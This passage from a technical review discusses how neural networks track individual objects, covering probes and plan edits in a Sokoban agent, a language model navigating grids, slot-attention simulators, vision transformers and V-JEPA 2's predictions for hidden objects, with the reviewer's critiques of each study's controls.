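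Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to read the agent's future behaviour. For every square, one probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it (up, down, left or right), or that it never would. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. The labels came from what the agent did in the rest of the episode.

The probes did far better than similar probes on the raw board. They needed only the 32 numbers at the square being probed, and adding the eight neighbouring squares made little difference. Like the Othello and chess probes, they read one square at a time, but they read what will happen there rather than what is there now.

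When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions as arrows on the board, the arrows tended to form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew over successive passes through the network, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, with several growing at once. In one level, the agent first planned a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed its planned target for the leftmost box. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps, which gave it 15 extra passes, the arrows predicted its later actions more and more accurately.

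They then tried to change the agent's plan in levels they built with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. To make it take the long route, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its direction for the long route's first move to the start of that route. The edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates, with random directions of similar size as a control.

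| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random directions are a surprisingly strong control. Their results varied widely between random sets, so some of them must have worked quite often. This may be because almost any disturbance on the short route can make the agent less likely to take it, and each level has only one other route. The box edit in layer 3 is the most convincing result for objects, because random directions hardly ever worked there.

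### How the plan grows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a separately trained network with the same design and found that many of its 96 channels can be read directly, without probes. Twenty channels each represent a direction in which a box will move, and are active on the squares from which the agent will push a box that way. Ten do the same for the agent's own moves, and another 29 combine several directions. Taufeeque and colleagues call these 59 the path channels.

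The network extends its plan using its filters, or *kernels*. Suppose a box is in column 2 and a target is in column 6 of the same row. The network first activates "push right" at column 2. Since that push moves the box to column 3, one kernel copies the activation to column 3, then to column 4, and so on. Another kernel works backwards from the target. To reach column 6, the box has to be pushed right from column 5, and before that from column 4. The two chains meet in the middle. These kernels encode how a push changes a box's position, so the agent has learned part of a world model without having one built in.

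Other kernels turn corners, but they are weaker, so the plan usually goes straight until something blocks it. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along the path and erase it as far as the last junction, where the plan can take another route. When two directions compete at one square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger is left. Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the negative activations erase the path by making them positive. This preserved the neighbouring part of the path in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold distant moves, and in 48.9% for channels that hold imminent ones.

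Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the channels to make the agent take a different next action. This worked 86.3% of the time with the box channels and 53.2% with the agent channels, which matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Earlier probes scored 82.5% and 20.7% on the same test. The researchers say those probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

From one step to the next, the network mostly carries forward information about where the boxes will go. It doesn't need to store their current positions, because they are visible in every image. When the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute them from the current image, the rate of solved levels fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%.

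### Box one or box two?

The path channels are tied to squares. An active "push right" channel at a square means that whichever box is on that square will go right. A plan for a particular box exists only as a chain of arrows starting at the box's current square. This is enough as long as the chains don't cross.

Suppose two of them do cross, at a square X. Box A is two squares to the left of X and box B is two squares above it. One target is two squares to the right of X and the other is two squares below. Here are two ways to solve the level:

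- Push A right, through X, to the right-hand target. Then push B down, through X, to the lower target.
- Push B down to X and then right, to the right-hand target. Then push A right to X and then down, to the lower target.

The two plans send the boxes to opposite targets. But in both, the next push is "right" on X and every square to its left and right, and "down" on every square above and below it. Bush and colleagues' labels for box pushes are identical across the whole board, so even a perfect version of their box probe couldn't distinguish the plans.

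The network that Taufeeque and colleagues examined handles crossings by using separate channels for pushes in about the next 10 steps and for later ones. If the agent will push one box right from X and later push another down from X, the short-term "right" channel and the long-term "down" channel are both active at X. The short-term "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel. After the first push, this suppression ends, and the "down" signal moves from the long-term channel to the short-term one.

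This separates the two pushes by time, not by box. At X, both plans above give "right" soon and "down" later. They differ only on the squares leading up to X, where the pushes from the left come first in the first plan and the pushes from above come first in the second. Someone who knew the order could work out which box goes where, but no identified channel has an entry for A or B.

Sokoban doesn't require a state for each individual box, because any box may go on any target. The agent might still have one. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first, and Taufeeque and colleagues say they can't explain how it switches. They also couldn't label 21 of the 96 channels, and some of these could encode a state for an individual box. But the agent may not need such a state even to return to the first box, since the unfinished chain of arrows still starts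 at the square where that box was left.

### A language model's map of a grid

The maze and Sokoban agents were each trained only on their own game. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a representation of the goal object in GPT-OSS-20B, a general language model from OpenAI. The model received a grid as text, with one token per square, and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. It could see the whole grid and wrote out its reasoning before each move. It attempted each of 300 grids ten times. The grids measured from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 and ranged from open rooms to dense mazes.

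Arghal and colleagues decoded the model's map from its activations at the end of the prompt, just before the reasoning starts. They trained a probe to label a square as agent, goal, wall, open or outside the grid, given these activations and the square's coordinates. They applied the probe to every coordinate to produce a complete map.

A nonlinear probe labelled around 70% of squares correctly, and 75.7% on 11 × 11 grids, where a linear one managed only 39.1%. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly. But the design of the probe can't support this. A linear probe's score for "goal" has the form

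w·a + ux + vy + c,

where a stands for the activations and (x, y) for the square. Changing the activations raises or lowers the score by the same amount on every square. The highest-scoring square is therefore the same whatever the activations are, and the probe can't find a goal that moves, however the model encodes its position. The Othello probes avoided this problem by having separate weights for each square.

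The nonlinear probe recognised the true goal square 83–99% of the time, depending on grid size, but it also labelled several nearby squares as the goal. When limited to one square, it was off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest grids. It was less accurate for walls. After the reasoning, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, while another probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. The model may keep less information about the layout once it has selected a move.

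### Wrong map or wrong goal?

Suppose the goal is four squares to the right of the agent, in the same row of an open room, and the agent moves up, which is a mistake on the true grid. If the decoded map places the goal one row higher, moving up is one of the two best first moves on that map, so the agent is heading for the right object but represents it in the wrong place. If the decoded map places the goal in the correct row, the agent might be pursuing something else, or it might have planned badly.

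For every move, Arghal and colleagues computed the best moves on the true grid and on the decoded map. They then counted how many of the agent's moves that were wrong on the true grid were correct on the decoded map.

| Wall density | Correct on true grid | Correct on decoded map | Mistakes that fit the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (open) | 100% | 94.6% | no mistakes |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
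| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 (maze) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Averaged over the grid sizes, 57.9% of mistakes were consistent with the probe's map. For those moves, a misplaced goal, agent or wall is a better explanation than the agent pursuing a different goal. The other 42.1% aren't evidence of a wrong goal, since bad planning or a probe error would look the same.

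I expect some mistakes would fit even a map that had nothing to do with the agent's choices. In an open room, two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so a misplaced goal will often make a wrong move look right. In a dense maze, usually only one move is correct, which may partly explain why the last column falls so steeply. The 57.9% would be easier to interpret alongside the figure for maps decoded from unrelated grids.

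Treating the decoded map as the agent's belief is also a problem, because the model must have had information about the grid that the probe missed. Overall, 82.5% of moves were correct on the map, but about 87% were correct on the true grid. Arghal and colleagues suggest that choosing a single square for the goal discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed several candidate positions, the maps fitted more moves than the true grid did, but extra candidates make almost any move easier to fit.

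Patching gave little evidence that the map causes behaviour. Patching in activations from a grid with the agent or the goal in a different place had no effect when it changed only one layer at the end of the prompt, where the probe had read the map. The agent's choices changed only when all layers were patched at once, either at the grid's tokens or at the token just before the action. The model can attend to the grid in the text while it reasons, so it may not need the copy that the probe reads. Judged by whether the agent uses them, the cheese channels are a much better candidate for an internal referent than this map.

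The clearest sign of a competing goal came from behaviour alone. Arghal and colleagues added a key to some grids. When the agent needed the key to open a door, it reached the goal every time. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect the agent learned an association from training data, where keys in games are usually worth collecting. The probe had no label for keys, so the map can't show whether the agent had misplaced the goal in these cases or was drawn to the key while its map was right.

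The researchers had also planned to hide parts of the grid until the agent came near, which would have tested whether a record of the goal lasts once it is out of view. GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls and towards dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, avoided the walls but not the dead ends. The researchers dropped this part, so in all the grids they analysed, the goal was in the text at every step.

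## Learned simulators: one slot per object or one shared code

Researchers mostly decoded information about board squares from the game-playing networks, and had to infer any object from its square. A learned simulator is a network trained to predict how a scene will change. Its designer can try to avoid this inference by reserving a separate vector, or *slot*, for each object. The alternative is a *distributed* code, in which the same activations can carry information about several objects at once and the format is learned entirely in training.

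A slot is only a place to store information, so whether it represents one particular object, and keeps representing it, depends on how the network fills it.

### Slot Attention

Many slot models build on a method that Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced. An ordinary image network first turns the picture into N feature vectors, one for each small region, with information about the region's position mixed in. Slot Attention then condenses these features into K slots:

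1. Draw K starting slots at random from a single bell-shaped distribution, whose mean and spread the network learns.
2. Compute a key for every feature and a query for every slot, both of length D. The score of a feature–slot pair is the dot product of the two, divided by √D.
3. For each feature, apply a softmax across the slots, which turns its scores into shares that add up to 1.
4. For each slot, take a weighted average of the features (more exactly, of a value vector computed from each). The weights are the slot's shares, rescaled to add up to 1.
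5. Update each slot with its average, using a small recurrent network that controls how much of the old content stays.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5. Locatello and colleagues used three rounds.

Step 3 differs from ordinary attention by normalising across the slots instead of the inputs. With ordinary attention, two slots could both concentrate on the same ball and ignore the other ball. Here, if one slot has 90% of a feature, the other slots share the remaining 10%.

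One round can be worked out by hand. Suppose the two red balls lie on the table, with the left one covering two regions and the right one covering one. Each region's feature vector has two numbers, for how far left and how far right the region is. To simplify the arithmetic, we use the vectors themselves as keys, queries and values, leave out the √D, and replace each slot's old content with its average. The starting slots are A = (0.6, 0.4) and B = (0.4, 0.6).

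| Feature | Score with A | Score with B | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left ball, (3, 0) | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Left ball, (2, 1) | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Right ball, (0, 3) | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

Dividing slot A's shares by their sum, 1.55, gives weights of 0.42, 0.35 and 0.23, so its new content is (1.96, 1.04). Slot B becomes (1.35, 1.65). The slots are now further apart, so the next round divides the features more sharply. A's shares of the three features become 0.86, 0.65 and 0.14 in the second round, and 0.99, 0.82 and 0.01 in the third. Each ball now has its own slot because the starting slots happened to differ slightly.

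The balls look the same, so only their positions could separate them. If the features had contained only colour and shape, both slots would have received the same mixture.

In unsupervised training, the network learns to reconstruct the image from its slots, without being told which regions form an object. A decoder turns each slot into a picture and a mask, and the masks determine how the pictures combine. Locatello and colleagues compared the masks with the true objects using the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which is 100% for a perfect grouping and about 0 for a random one. Slot Attention scored 98.8% on scenes of simple 3D shapes and 91.3% on scenes of flat shapes. A network that used ordinary layers to produce its slots scored about 60% on both.

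### Why slot A is not a name

All the slots start from the same distribution and go through the same weights, so no slot is specialised. Locatello and colleagues prove that reordering the starting slots reorders the final ones in the same way and changes nothing else. If slot A had started at (0.4, 0.6) and slot B at (0.6, 0.4), slot B would have ended up with the left ball.

Because of this symmetry, any slot can hold any object, and users can add slots after training. Locatello and colleagues trained a model with seven slots and then ran it with eleven on scenes with more objects.

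But the symmetry also means that a slot's number can't work like a name in the logical model, where a name refers to the same object over time. If the network draws new starting slots for every frame of a video, each ball is equally likely to end up in either slot in every frame. The chance that the two slots keep the same balls through ten frames is 1/2⁹, or about 0.2%, even if the network separates the balls perfectly.

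Kipf, Elsayed and colleagues (2021) show this effect in *Conditional Object-Centric Learning from Video*. They computed the ARI over whole videos, so a slot scores well only if it stays with one object throughout. On videos of simple moving shapes, Slot Attention applied to each frame separately scored 7.3%, while SAVi, their video version, scored 92.8%.

### Carrying a slot from frame to frame

SAVi (Slot Attention for Video) alternates between two steps. The *corrector*, which is Slot Attention, updates the slots using the current frame. The *predictor*, a transformer layer in which the slots exchange information, then predicts each slot's next state. These predictions replace the random starting slots for the next frame.

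Suppose slot A holds the left ball, which is rolling to the right. The predictor can move A's position slightly to the right, so that in the next frame the ball's features match A better than any other slot, and A gets the ball again. The predicted slot is the only link between the two frames. SAVi does not check that the ball A gets in the new frame is the one it held before, and while the ball is hidden, A depends on the predictor alone.

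Kipf and colleagues also let the user choose which object a slot follows by providing the object's centre of mass or bounding box in the first frame. This is closer to naming, since the choice comes from outside the model. They trained these models on six-frame clips to predict optical flow, the movement of each part of the image. With centres of mass as hints, SAVi scored 93.8% on simulated collisions between simple shapes and 78.3% on videos with scanned everyday objects and photographic backgrounds.

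Several later systems keep this design. *SAVi++* (2022) extends it towards real-world video. *Slot-MPC* (2026) uses SAVi's slots for planning, and trains a model to predict future slots from past slots and a sequence of actions.

### Splitting, merging and swapping

A slot model can split one object between several slots. Kipf and colleagues point out that this isn't always a mistake, because what counts as an object depends on the task. A robot that has to grip a mug, for example, may need a separate slot for the handle. First-frame hints help partly because they specify which division the user wants.

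*Merging* can happen because the slots are symmetric. If A and B both hold (0.5, 0.5), every feature divides equally between them, so both become (1.67, 1.33), a blend of the two balls, and they stay identical in every later round. Random starting slots make an exact tie unlikely, but *Unlocking Slot Attention by Changing Optimal Transport Costs* (2023) points out that slots can become similar after an update and are then hard to separate. It proposes a modified attention step that can break ties. Unlike merging two records that turn out to describe the same object, this kind of merging loses a distinction that the network should have kept.

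*Swapping* matters most for keeping track of individuals. SAVi matches slots to features, so two balls that look alike are most at risk when they come close together and the predictor gets their motion wrong. If they bounce off each other but were predicted to roll past, each slot starts the next frame nearer to the wrong ball. If one ball is heavy and the other hollow, any record of the first ball's weight is then attached to the hollow one.

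The usual score, the ARI, doesn't distinguish these failures well. In a long clip of two equal-sized balls, the ARI is about 75% if two slots each hold half of one ball throughout and a third slot holds the other ball. It is 0 if a single slot holds both balls. If each ball has its own slot but the slots swap balls halfway through, the ARI is also about 0, but if they swap 90% of the way through, it is 64%. An average of 92.8% could therefore come from slightly wrong outlines in every video or from complete swaps in a few.

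### Objects in a shared code

Saanum, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2024), in *Next State Prediction Gives Rise to Entangled, Yet Compositional Representations of Objects*, tested whether networks without slots learn to separate objects anyway. They trained four of these and two with slots:

| Model | Code | What it learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-encoder | Shared | Reconstruct the current frame |
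| Sequential auto-encoder | Shared | Reconstruct the next frame |
| CRL | Shared | Give a frame and an altered copy of it similar codes |
| CWM | Shared | Predict the code of the next frame |
| Slot Attention | Slots | Reconstruct frames |
| CSWM | Slots | Predict the slots of the next frame |

CRL, CWM and CSWM are *contrastive*, meaning that training also pushes their codes away from those of unrelated frames. CWM and CSWM have the same training objective, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of slots.

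Saanum and colleagues trained the models on five sets of synthetic videos, from coloured blocks on a grid to simulated 3D collisions. They then had each model predict ten steps ahead, or three in the 3D videos, without seeing new frames. A prediction counted as correct if its code was closer to the code of the true final frame than to that of any other frame in a set of 1,000 candidates. CWM did as well as the slotted CSWM, and better on some datasets.

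Their *separability* measure uses pairs of frames in which exactly one object has changed. They encode both frames and take the absolute difference of the two codes, number by number. A linear classifier then predicts from this difference which object changed. With the largest training sets, CWM came close to 100% on the two simplest datasets and reached around 70% on the three harder ones. Chance is 25% on one of the harder sets, which has four shapes, and 20% on another, which has five cubes. Networks with random weights scored only slightly above chance.

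Separability can be high even when objects share neurons. Suppose that moving ball a changes two activations by 0.9 and 0.3, while moving ball b changes them by 0.3 and 0.9. Both activations respond to both balls, but a classifier can always identify which ball moved by checking which activation changed more. Saanum and colleagues found this kind of overlap in the trained networks and describe it as "entangled, yet compositional".

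They suggest the overlap may be useful. In CWM, pushing one block along the grid changed the code in much the same way as pushing another block in the same direction. In the slotted model, the changes were similar mainly when the same object moved. A shared code might therefore let a network apply what it learns about one object's motion to other objects. This is a hypothesis, because the comparison shows that the overlap and the similar changes occur together but not that one helps the other.

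Predicting the next frame made a large difference to separability. CRL, which trained on single frames, stayed near chance, and the sequential auto-encoder generally did better than the static one. But the static auto-encoder reconstructed new 3D scenes more accurately, even though objects were much less separable in its code. A network can evidently reconstruct images well without a code that keeps the objects apart.

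In at least some of the datasets, the objects differed in colour or shape, so the classifier could succeed there by detecting that "the red one" changed. Two identical balls would be a harder test. The measure is also a probe, and without an intervention it can't show that the network uses the separation when it predicts.

### Inside two game simulators

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed and intervened on two simulators without slots, IRIS and DIAMOND, trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS cuts each 64 × 64 image into a 4 × 4 grid, replaces each cell with one of 512 learned tokens, and predicts the next tokens with a transformer. DIAMOND generates the next image by removing noise step by step.

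Zhang trained probes on 10,000 frames per game to read out positions, with the true values taken from the console's memory. The score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. These are the best linear results for Breakout:

| Probe input | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
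| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |

The last two columns are not evidence of learning, because raw pixels do just as well. The ball result is more informative, but its pixel baseline may be too weak. A colour image of this size contains 12,288 numbers, more than the number of frames, so a linear probe on pixels can easily overfit. The strongly negative score suggests that it did. In Pong, which has a simpler scene, linear probes for the ball reached 0.97 on IRIS and 0.98 on DIAMOND.

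In IRIS, the ball's position was already available before the transformer. Probes for horizontal position scored 0.83 on the part that turns images into tokens and only 0.85 on the transformer's layers. Zhang interprets this to mean that the tokens encode where things are and the transformer models how they change, but probes on single frames can't confirm the transformer's role.

For the interventions, Zhang added a multiple α of a probe's learned direction to the activations in layer 5 of IRIS. Zhang then measured how much the predicted next tokens changed, using KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are the same. The divergence increased with |α|, with a correlation of about 0.97. Zhang concludes that the network uses these directions.

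That number is much weaker evidence than it looks, because in a smooth network a small push in almost any direction changes the KL divergence roughly in proportion to α². If the pushes are evenly spaced from zero upwards, the correlation between α and α² is about 0.97, so a meaningless direction could give the same result. Random directions worked surprisingly often in the Sokoban experiments, but Zhang reports no comparison with them. The size of the effect is a little more informative. At α = 40 the divergence was 0.033 for the paddle but only 0.002 for the ball. A more convincing test would push along the ball's direction and check that the ball appears in the new place in the predicted image.

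Zhang also replaced tokens one at a time with zeros, an average token or a random one. The order of importance was nearly the same for all three replacements. The most important token in Breakout was the top-left cell, which contains the score and some bricks, and replacing it changed about half of the predicted tokens. A token's importance had a correlation of about 0.56 with its distance from the ball in Breakout, and only 0.13 in Pong. Each token covers a 16 × 16 block of pixels, so IRIS has one token for each region of the screen rather than one for each object.

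Liu and Chen (2026), in *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure*, used stricter controls. They gave three small prediction networks the objects' states directly, so the networks didn't have to find objects in an image. They then suppressed directions in the hidden state associated with contact between objects, and compared how much this harmed predictions with the effect of suppressing random and mismatched directions. The result was clearest for contact directions during collisions. Suppressing directions related to hidden objects also affected predictions, but this effect couldn't be cleanly separated from that of the control directions.

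### Which patches belong together

Large pretrained vision transformers also lack slots. They keep one vector per image patch, so a code for an object would have to connect the vectors of its patches. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell from two patch vectors whether the patches belong to the same object.

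A probe that adds a score for each patch, w·x + w·y + b, can't do this in general, for the same reason that linear probes failed on black and white discs in Othello. Multiplying x by y instead of adding them works, because the product of two numbers is positive exactly when their signs agree. Li and colleagues used a version of this for long vectors, in which the probe learns which combinations of x and y to multiply.

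Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so always answering "different" is right 72.6% of the time. The best probes reached 90.2% on DINOv2-Large, 84.2% on a transformer trained to classify images, and 82.9% on CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. They reached only 76.3% on MAE, which learns to fill in missing patches. This low figure suggests that the signal comes from the training objective and not only from the architecture.

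This supports the finding of Saanum and colleagues that networks can separate objects without slots, but it complicates their account of why. DINOv2 learns from still images by making its codes for different altered views of an image agree. That is closer to how CRL was trained than to next-frame prediction, yet CRL stayed near chance. Next-frame prediction isn't necessary in general, but it may still have been what mattered for small networks trained on video, since the networks differ greatly in size and design and the two measures aren't the same.

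Li and colleagues also tested a picture of two identical red cars, a different red car and a red boat. In the middle layers of DINOv2, the probe increasingly distinguished the individual cars, including the identical two. In later layers it grouped all the cars together, so the network seems to lose much of the distinction between individuals and mainly represent the kind of object.

In a picture with four identical cars, Li and colleagues subtracted the vectors for patches of one car from those for the matching patches of each of the others. The differences formed three clusters, one for each of the other cars, which they interpret as a code for each individual. But matching patches on two cars also differ in position by the same offset for every patch, so a code for position would give the same clusters. A still image can't show whether the code would follow a car that moved. Position also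 became harder to decode in the later layers, where the identical cars were no longer distinct.

To test whether the network uses the signal, Li and colleagues took the part of each patch vector that the probe reads and shuffled it between patches. Accuracy at outlining individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, and the network's own training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. Replacing that part with the average for the true object raised accuracy to 37.0%. The effects were modest and in the expected direction, and Li and colleagues say these results don't establish a causal link between binding and task performance.

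Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, finds that the signal weakens with distance. On large objects in DINOv3, the probe gave nearby patches of the same object an average probability of 0.74 of belonging together, but only 0.50 when they were 22 to 32 patches apart. The curve fits

P(same | d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c,

where d is the distance in patches. On a second set of photographs, λ was about 5.5, so the part above the floor c shrinks to 37% of its value every 5.5 patches. The floor was about 0.43. Some decline is to be expected, since neighbouring patches look alike whatever they belong to.

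The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at recognising that two patches came from different objects when both objects belonged to the same class, such as two chairs. This is the more damaging result for internal referents. The gap remained after Singal matched the pairs for distance or object size, and it was about twice as large as the gap for a simple comparison of patch similarity. Among smaller objects on the second dataset, the gap rose to 27.8 points. Two red balls are a case of this kind, and high overall accuracy can hide the weakness because most pairs in a photograph are easier.

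### What slots add to reinforcement learning

If slots give an agent a better grasp of objects, they might also help it learn faster. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov, 2026) allows a fairly direct comparison. Its agent, ObjectZero, adds slots to EfficientZeroV2, an algorithm that plans by searching through predicted futures and uses one code for the whole scene. The two share most of their program and settings. One task was to touch a target with a robot finger without first touching any of several distractors, and the other was to lift a block with a robot arm.

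ObjectZero learned faster than the other slot-based agents on the first task and slightly outperformed the best of them on the second. It did about as well as EfficientZeroV2 on both, so replacing the shared code with slots made little difference on these tasks.

Nishimoto and Matsubara (2026), in *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, report larger gains. They say their agent, STICA, learns from less experience and reaches better final performance than leading agents on two sets of tasks with many objects. But STICA also stores the static background separately and estimates which objects matter for the next decision, so its advantage can't be credited to slots alone.

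Both agents must handle the random order of the slots. ObjectZero starts each step's slots from those of the previous step, much as SAVi does. STICA lets the order vary and then pairs each new slot with the predicted slot it most resembles. Either method could fail when two identical balls come close together, since only position and any stored history would distinguish their slots.

The parts of these agents that choose actions ignore slot order. ObjectZero adds up the information from all its slots, and STICA's policy treats them as an unordered set. Neither policy can therefore identify a ball by its slot number, and a fact about a particular ball, such as its weight, can affect the choice of action only if it is part of the slot's content. Neither of ObjectZero's tasks requires a record of such facts, because the current image is enough to locate the finger's target and the arm has only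 one block to lift.

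## Video models: what is kept of a hidden object

A simulator with slots can store its representation of an object in a slot while the object is out of sight, but most large video models have no slots. They learn from ordinary footage, in which hands, furniture and people often hide things, so predicting that footage well seems to require some record of hidden objects. Researchers have tested whether the models keep such a record by measuring how badly they predict impossible videos and, more recently, by examining what they predict for the hidden region.

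### How V-JEPA 2 fills in missing video

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a model of that name on more than a million hours of internet video. It cuts a video into *tubelets*, blocks that are two frames long and 16 × 16 pixels across. A clip of 32 frames at 256 × 256 pixels gives 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 of these tokens. A training step works like this:

1. Remove many of the tokens.
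2. The *encoder*, a transformer, turns the remaining tokens into vectors.
3. The *predictor*, a second transformer, receives these vectors and a placeholder for each missing token, which marks its position. It outputs a vector for each placeholder.
4. A slowly updated copy of the encoder processes the complete video. Its vectors for the missing tokens are the targets, and the error is the absolute difference between predictions and targets.

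The targets come from a separate copy of the encoder because the encoder could otherwise reduce the error to zero by giving every video the same vector. Predicting vectors instead of pixels lets the model ignore unpredictable details, such as the position of each leaf on a tree. The predictor is the part to examine for hidden objects because it must fill in regions that the encoder never received.

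### Surprise at impossible videos

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tests the earlier V-JEPA with a method from infant research. In one video, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out. In a matching video, it never comes out. Infants tend to look longer at the second, impossible event. For the network, *surprise* means the distance between the vectors it predicts for the next frames and the vectors it computes once those frames arrive. The network passes if its surprise is higher for the impossible video.

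V-JEPA passed on 98% of pairs from IntPhys, a benchmark of computer-generated scenes, while untrained networks passed on close to 50%. On two other benchmarks, V-JEPA passed on 66% and 62%. A network that predicts pixels and two multimodal language models from the same period did little better than untrained networks. On the IntPhys pairs about object permanence, smaller V-JEPA models averaged 85.7%, compared with 51.4% without training. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a network can learn intuitive physics from video without built-in knowledge of objects.

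These are best-case scores, because for each model and property the researchers chose the number of context frames that gave the highest accuracy. Surprise is also an indirect measure. It shows that the network predicted one video worse than the other, but not what it predicted behind the screen.

### Two worlds that differ only in the gap

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, directly examined the predictions of the released V-JEPA 2, with its weights frozen, for the hidden region. In their synthetic scenes, a ball rolls along a straight path at constant speed. From a certain frame on, the ball keeps rolling in one version of the scene and is gone in the other. The two versions differ only inside a band along the ball's path.

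They removed the band's tokens from that frame onwards, so the network received the same input for both versions. The predictor then filled in the band, and they checked which version its vectors resembled more. In this test, the ball is hidden only by the missing tokens, not by anything in the scene, and the correct prediction is that it is still rolling inside the band.

If ẑ is the prediction, and z_present and z_absent are the encoder's vectors for the two versions, the signed distance is

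e = ( ‖ẑ − z_absent‖₁ − ‖ẑ − z_present‖₁ ) / ‖z_present − z_absent‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values. It is 1 if the prediction matches the version with the ball exactly, −1 if it matches the version without it, and 0 if it is equally far from both. For example, let z_absent = (0, 0), z_present = (1, 1) and ẑ = (0.3, 0.5). The distances are 0.8 and 1.2, so e = (0.8 − 1.2)/2 = −0.2. The prediction counts as "absent", even though it lies 40% of the way towards the ball.

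Errors unrelated to the ball can also push e towards zero. The prediction (5, −3) is at a distance of 8 from both versions, so e = 0, although its two numbers average 1, as in the version with the ball. Xie and Alanwar therefore also report a projection, which measures how far a prediction lies along the line from "absent" (0) to "present" (1). The projection is 0.4 in the first example and 1 in the second.

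### A rolling ball, a resting ball and a ball in a box

The table gives the share of 60 scenes in which the prediction was closer to the version with the ball. The results are for ViT-H, the middle of the three model sizes. The control scenes never had a ball. "Last view" is the score for copying the encoder's vectors from the last moment the ball was visible.

| Seconds since last visible | 0 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 1.07 | 2.93 |
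|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 92% | 0% | 18% | 3% | 0% |
| Moving, control | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Moving, last view | 98% | 100% | 92% | 58% | 8% |
| Stationary ball | 100% | 83% | 63% | 52% | 25% |
| Stationary, control | 67% | 23% | 7% | 0% | 2% |
| Stationary, last view | 92% | 80% | 98% | 98% | 100% |

The prediction for the moving ball switches to "absent" within about 0.3 seconds. The largest model did little better, with 17% at 0.27 seconds, and the smallest also had 0%. The models do better with the stationary ball, but from 0.53 seconds on, the three sizes keep it in only 13–41% of scenes on average, while repeating the last view would keep it in about 97%. Repeating the last view also works for a while with the moving ball, because the ball moves only 24 pixels a second and the larger balls still overlap their old positions after one second.

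In a separate test, an opaque box closed over the ball and later opened. This is closer to a ball behind a screen, since the box is a visible part of the scene. When the box carried the ball along, the predictor put the ball inside it in 5% of scenes after half a second and in none after two seconds. When the box stayed where it was, the predictor did so in 3% to 17% of scenes. The share was at most 7% when the box never held a ball or when the ball left the frame as the box closed.

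Xie and Alanwar describe this as a finding about synthetic scenes. All their curves come from one renderer, with one path, one speed and rigid boxes. They haven't run the two-version test on real footage of hidden objects, and they didn't test V-JEPA 2-AC, the version that plans robot actions, or the newer V-JEPA 2.1.

### What the encoder contains and the predictor leaves out

A linear probe on the encoder's vectors detected a ball in view with an accuracy of 1.00, even when the ball's radius was 4 pixels. The vectors for a closed box still indicated whether there was a ball inside, with an accuracy of 0.91–1.00 for the 3.5 seconds after it closed. The encoder processes all the frames together and can combine the closed box with earlier frames that show the ball, so this isn't quite memory. But the predictor works within the same window of frames.

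Xie and Alanwar then applied the encoder's probe to what the predictor filled in when the box opened. The probe detected a ball in 2% of scenes after half a second and in none later. Information about the ball therefore seems to be lost in the predictor.

A new probe, trained on the predictor's output, distinguished scenes with a ball in the box from both controls with 99–100% accuracy. The output therefore still contains some information about the hidden ball, but it lacks the pattern that the encoder produces for a visible one, so anything that reads the output as a picture of the scene would find the box empty.

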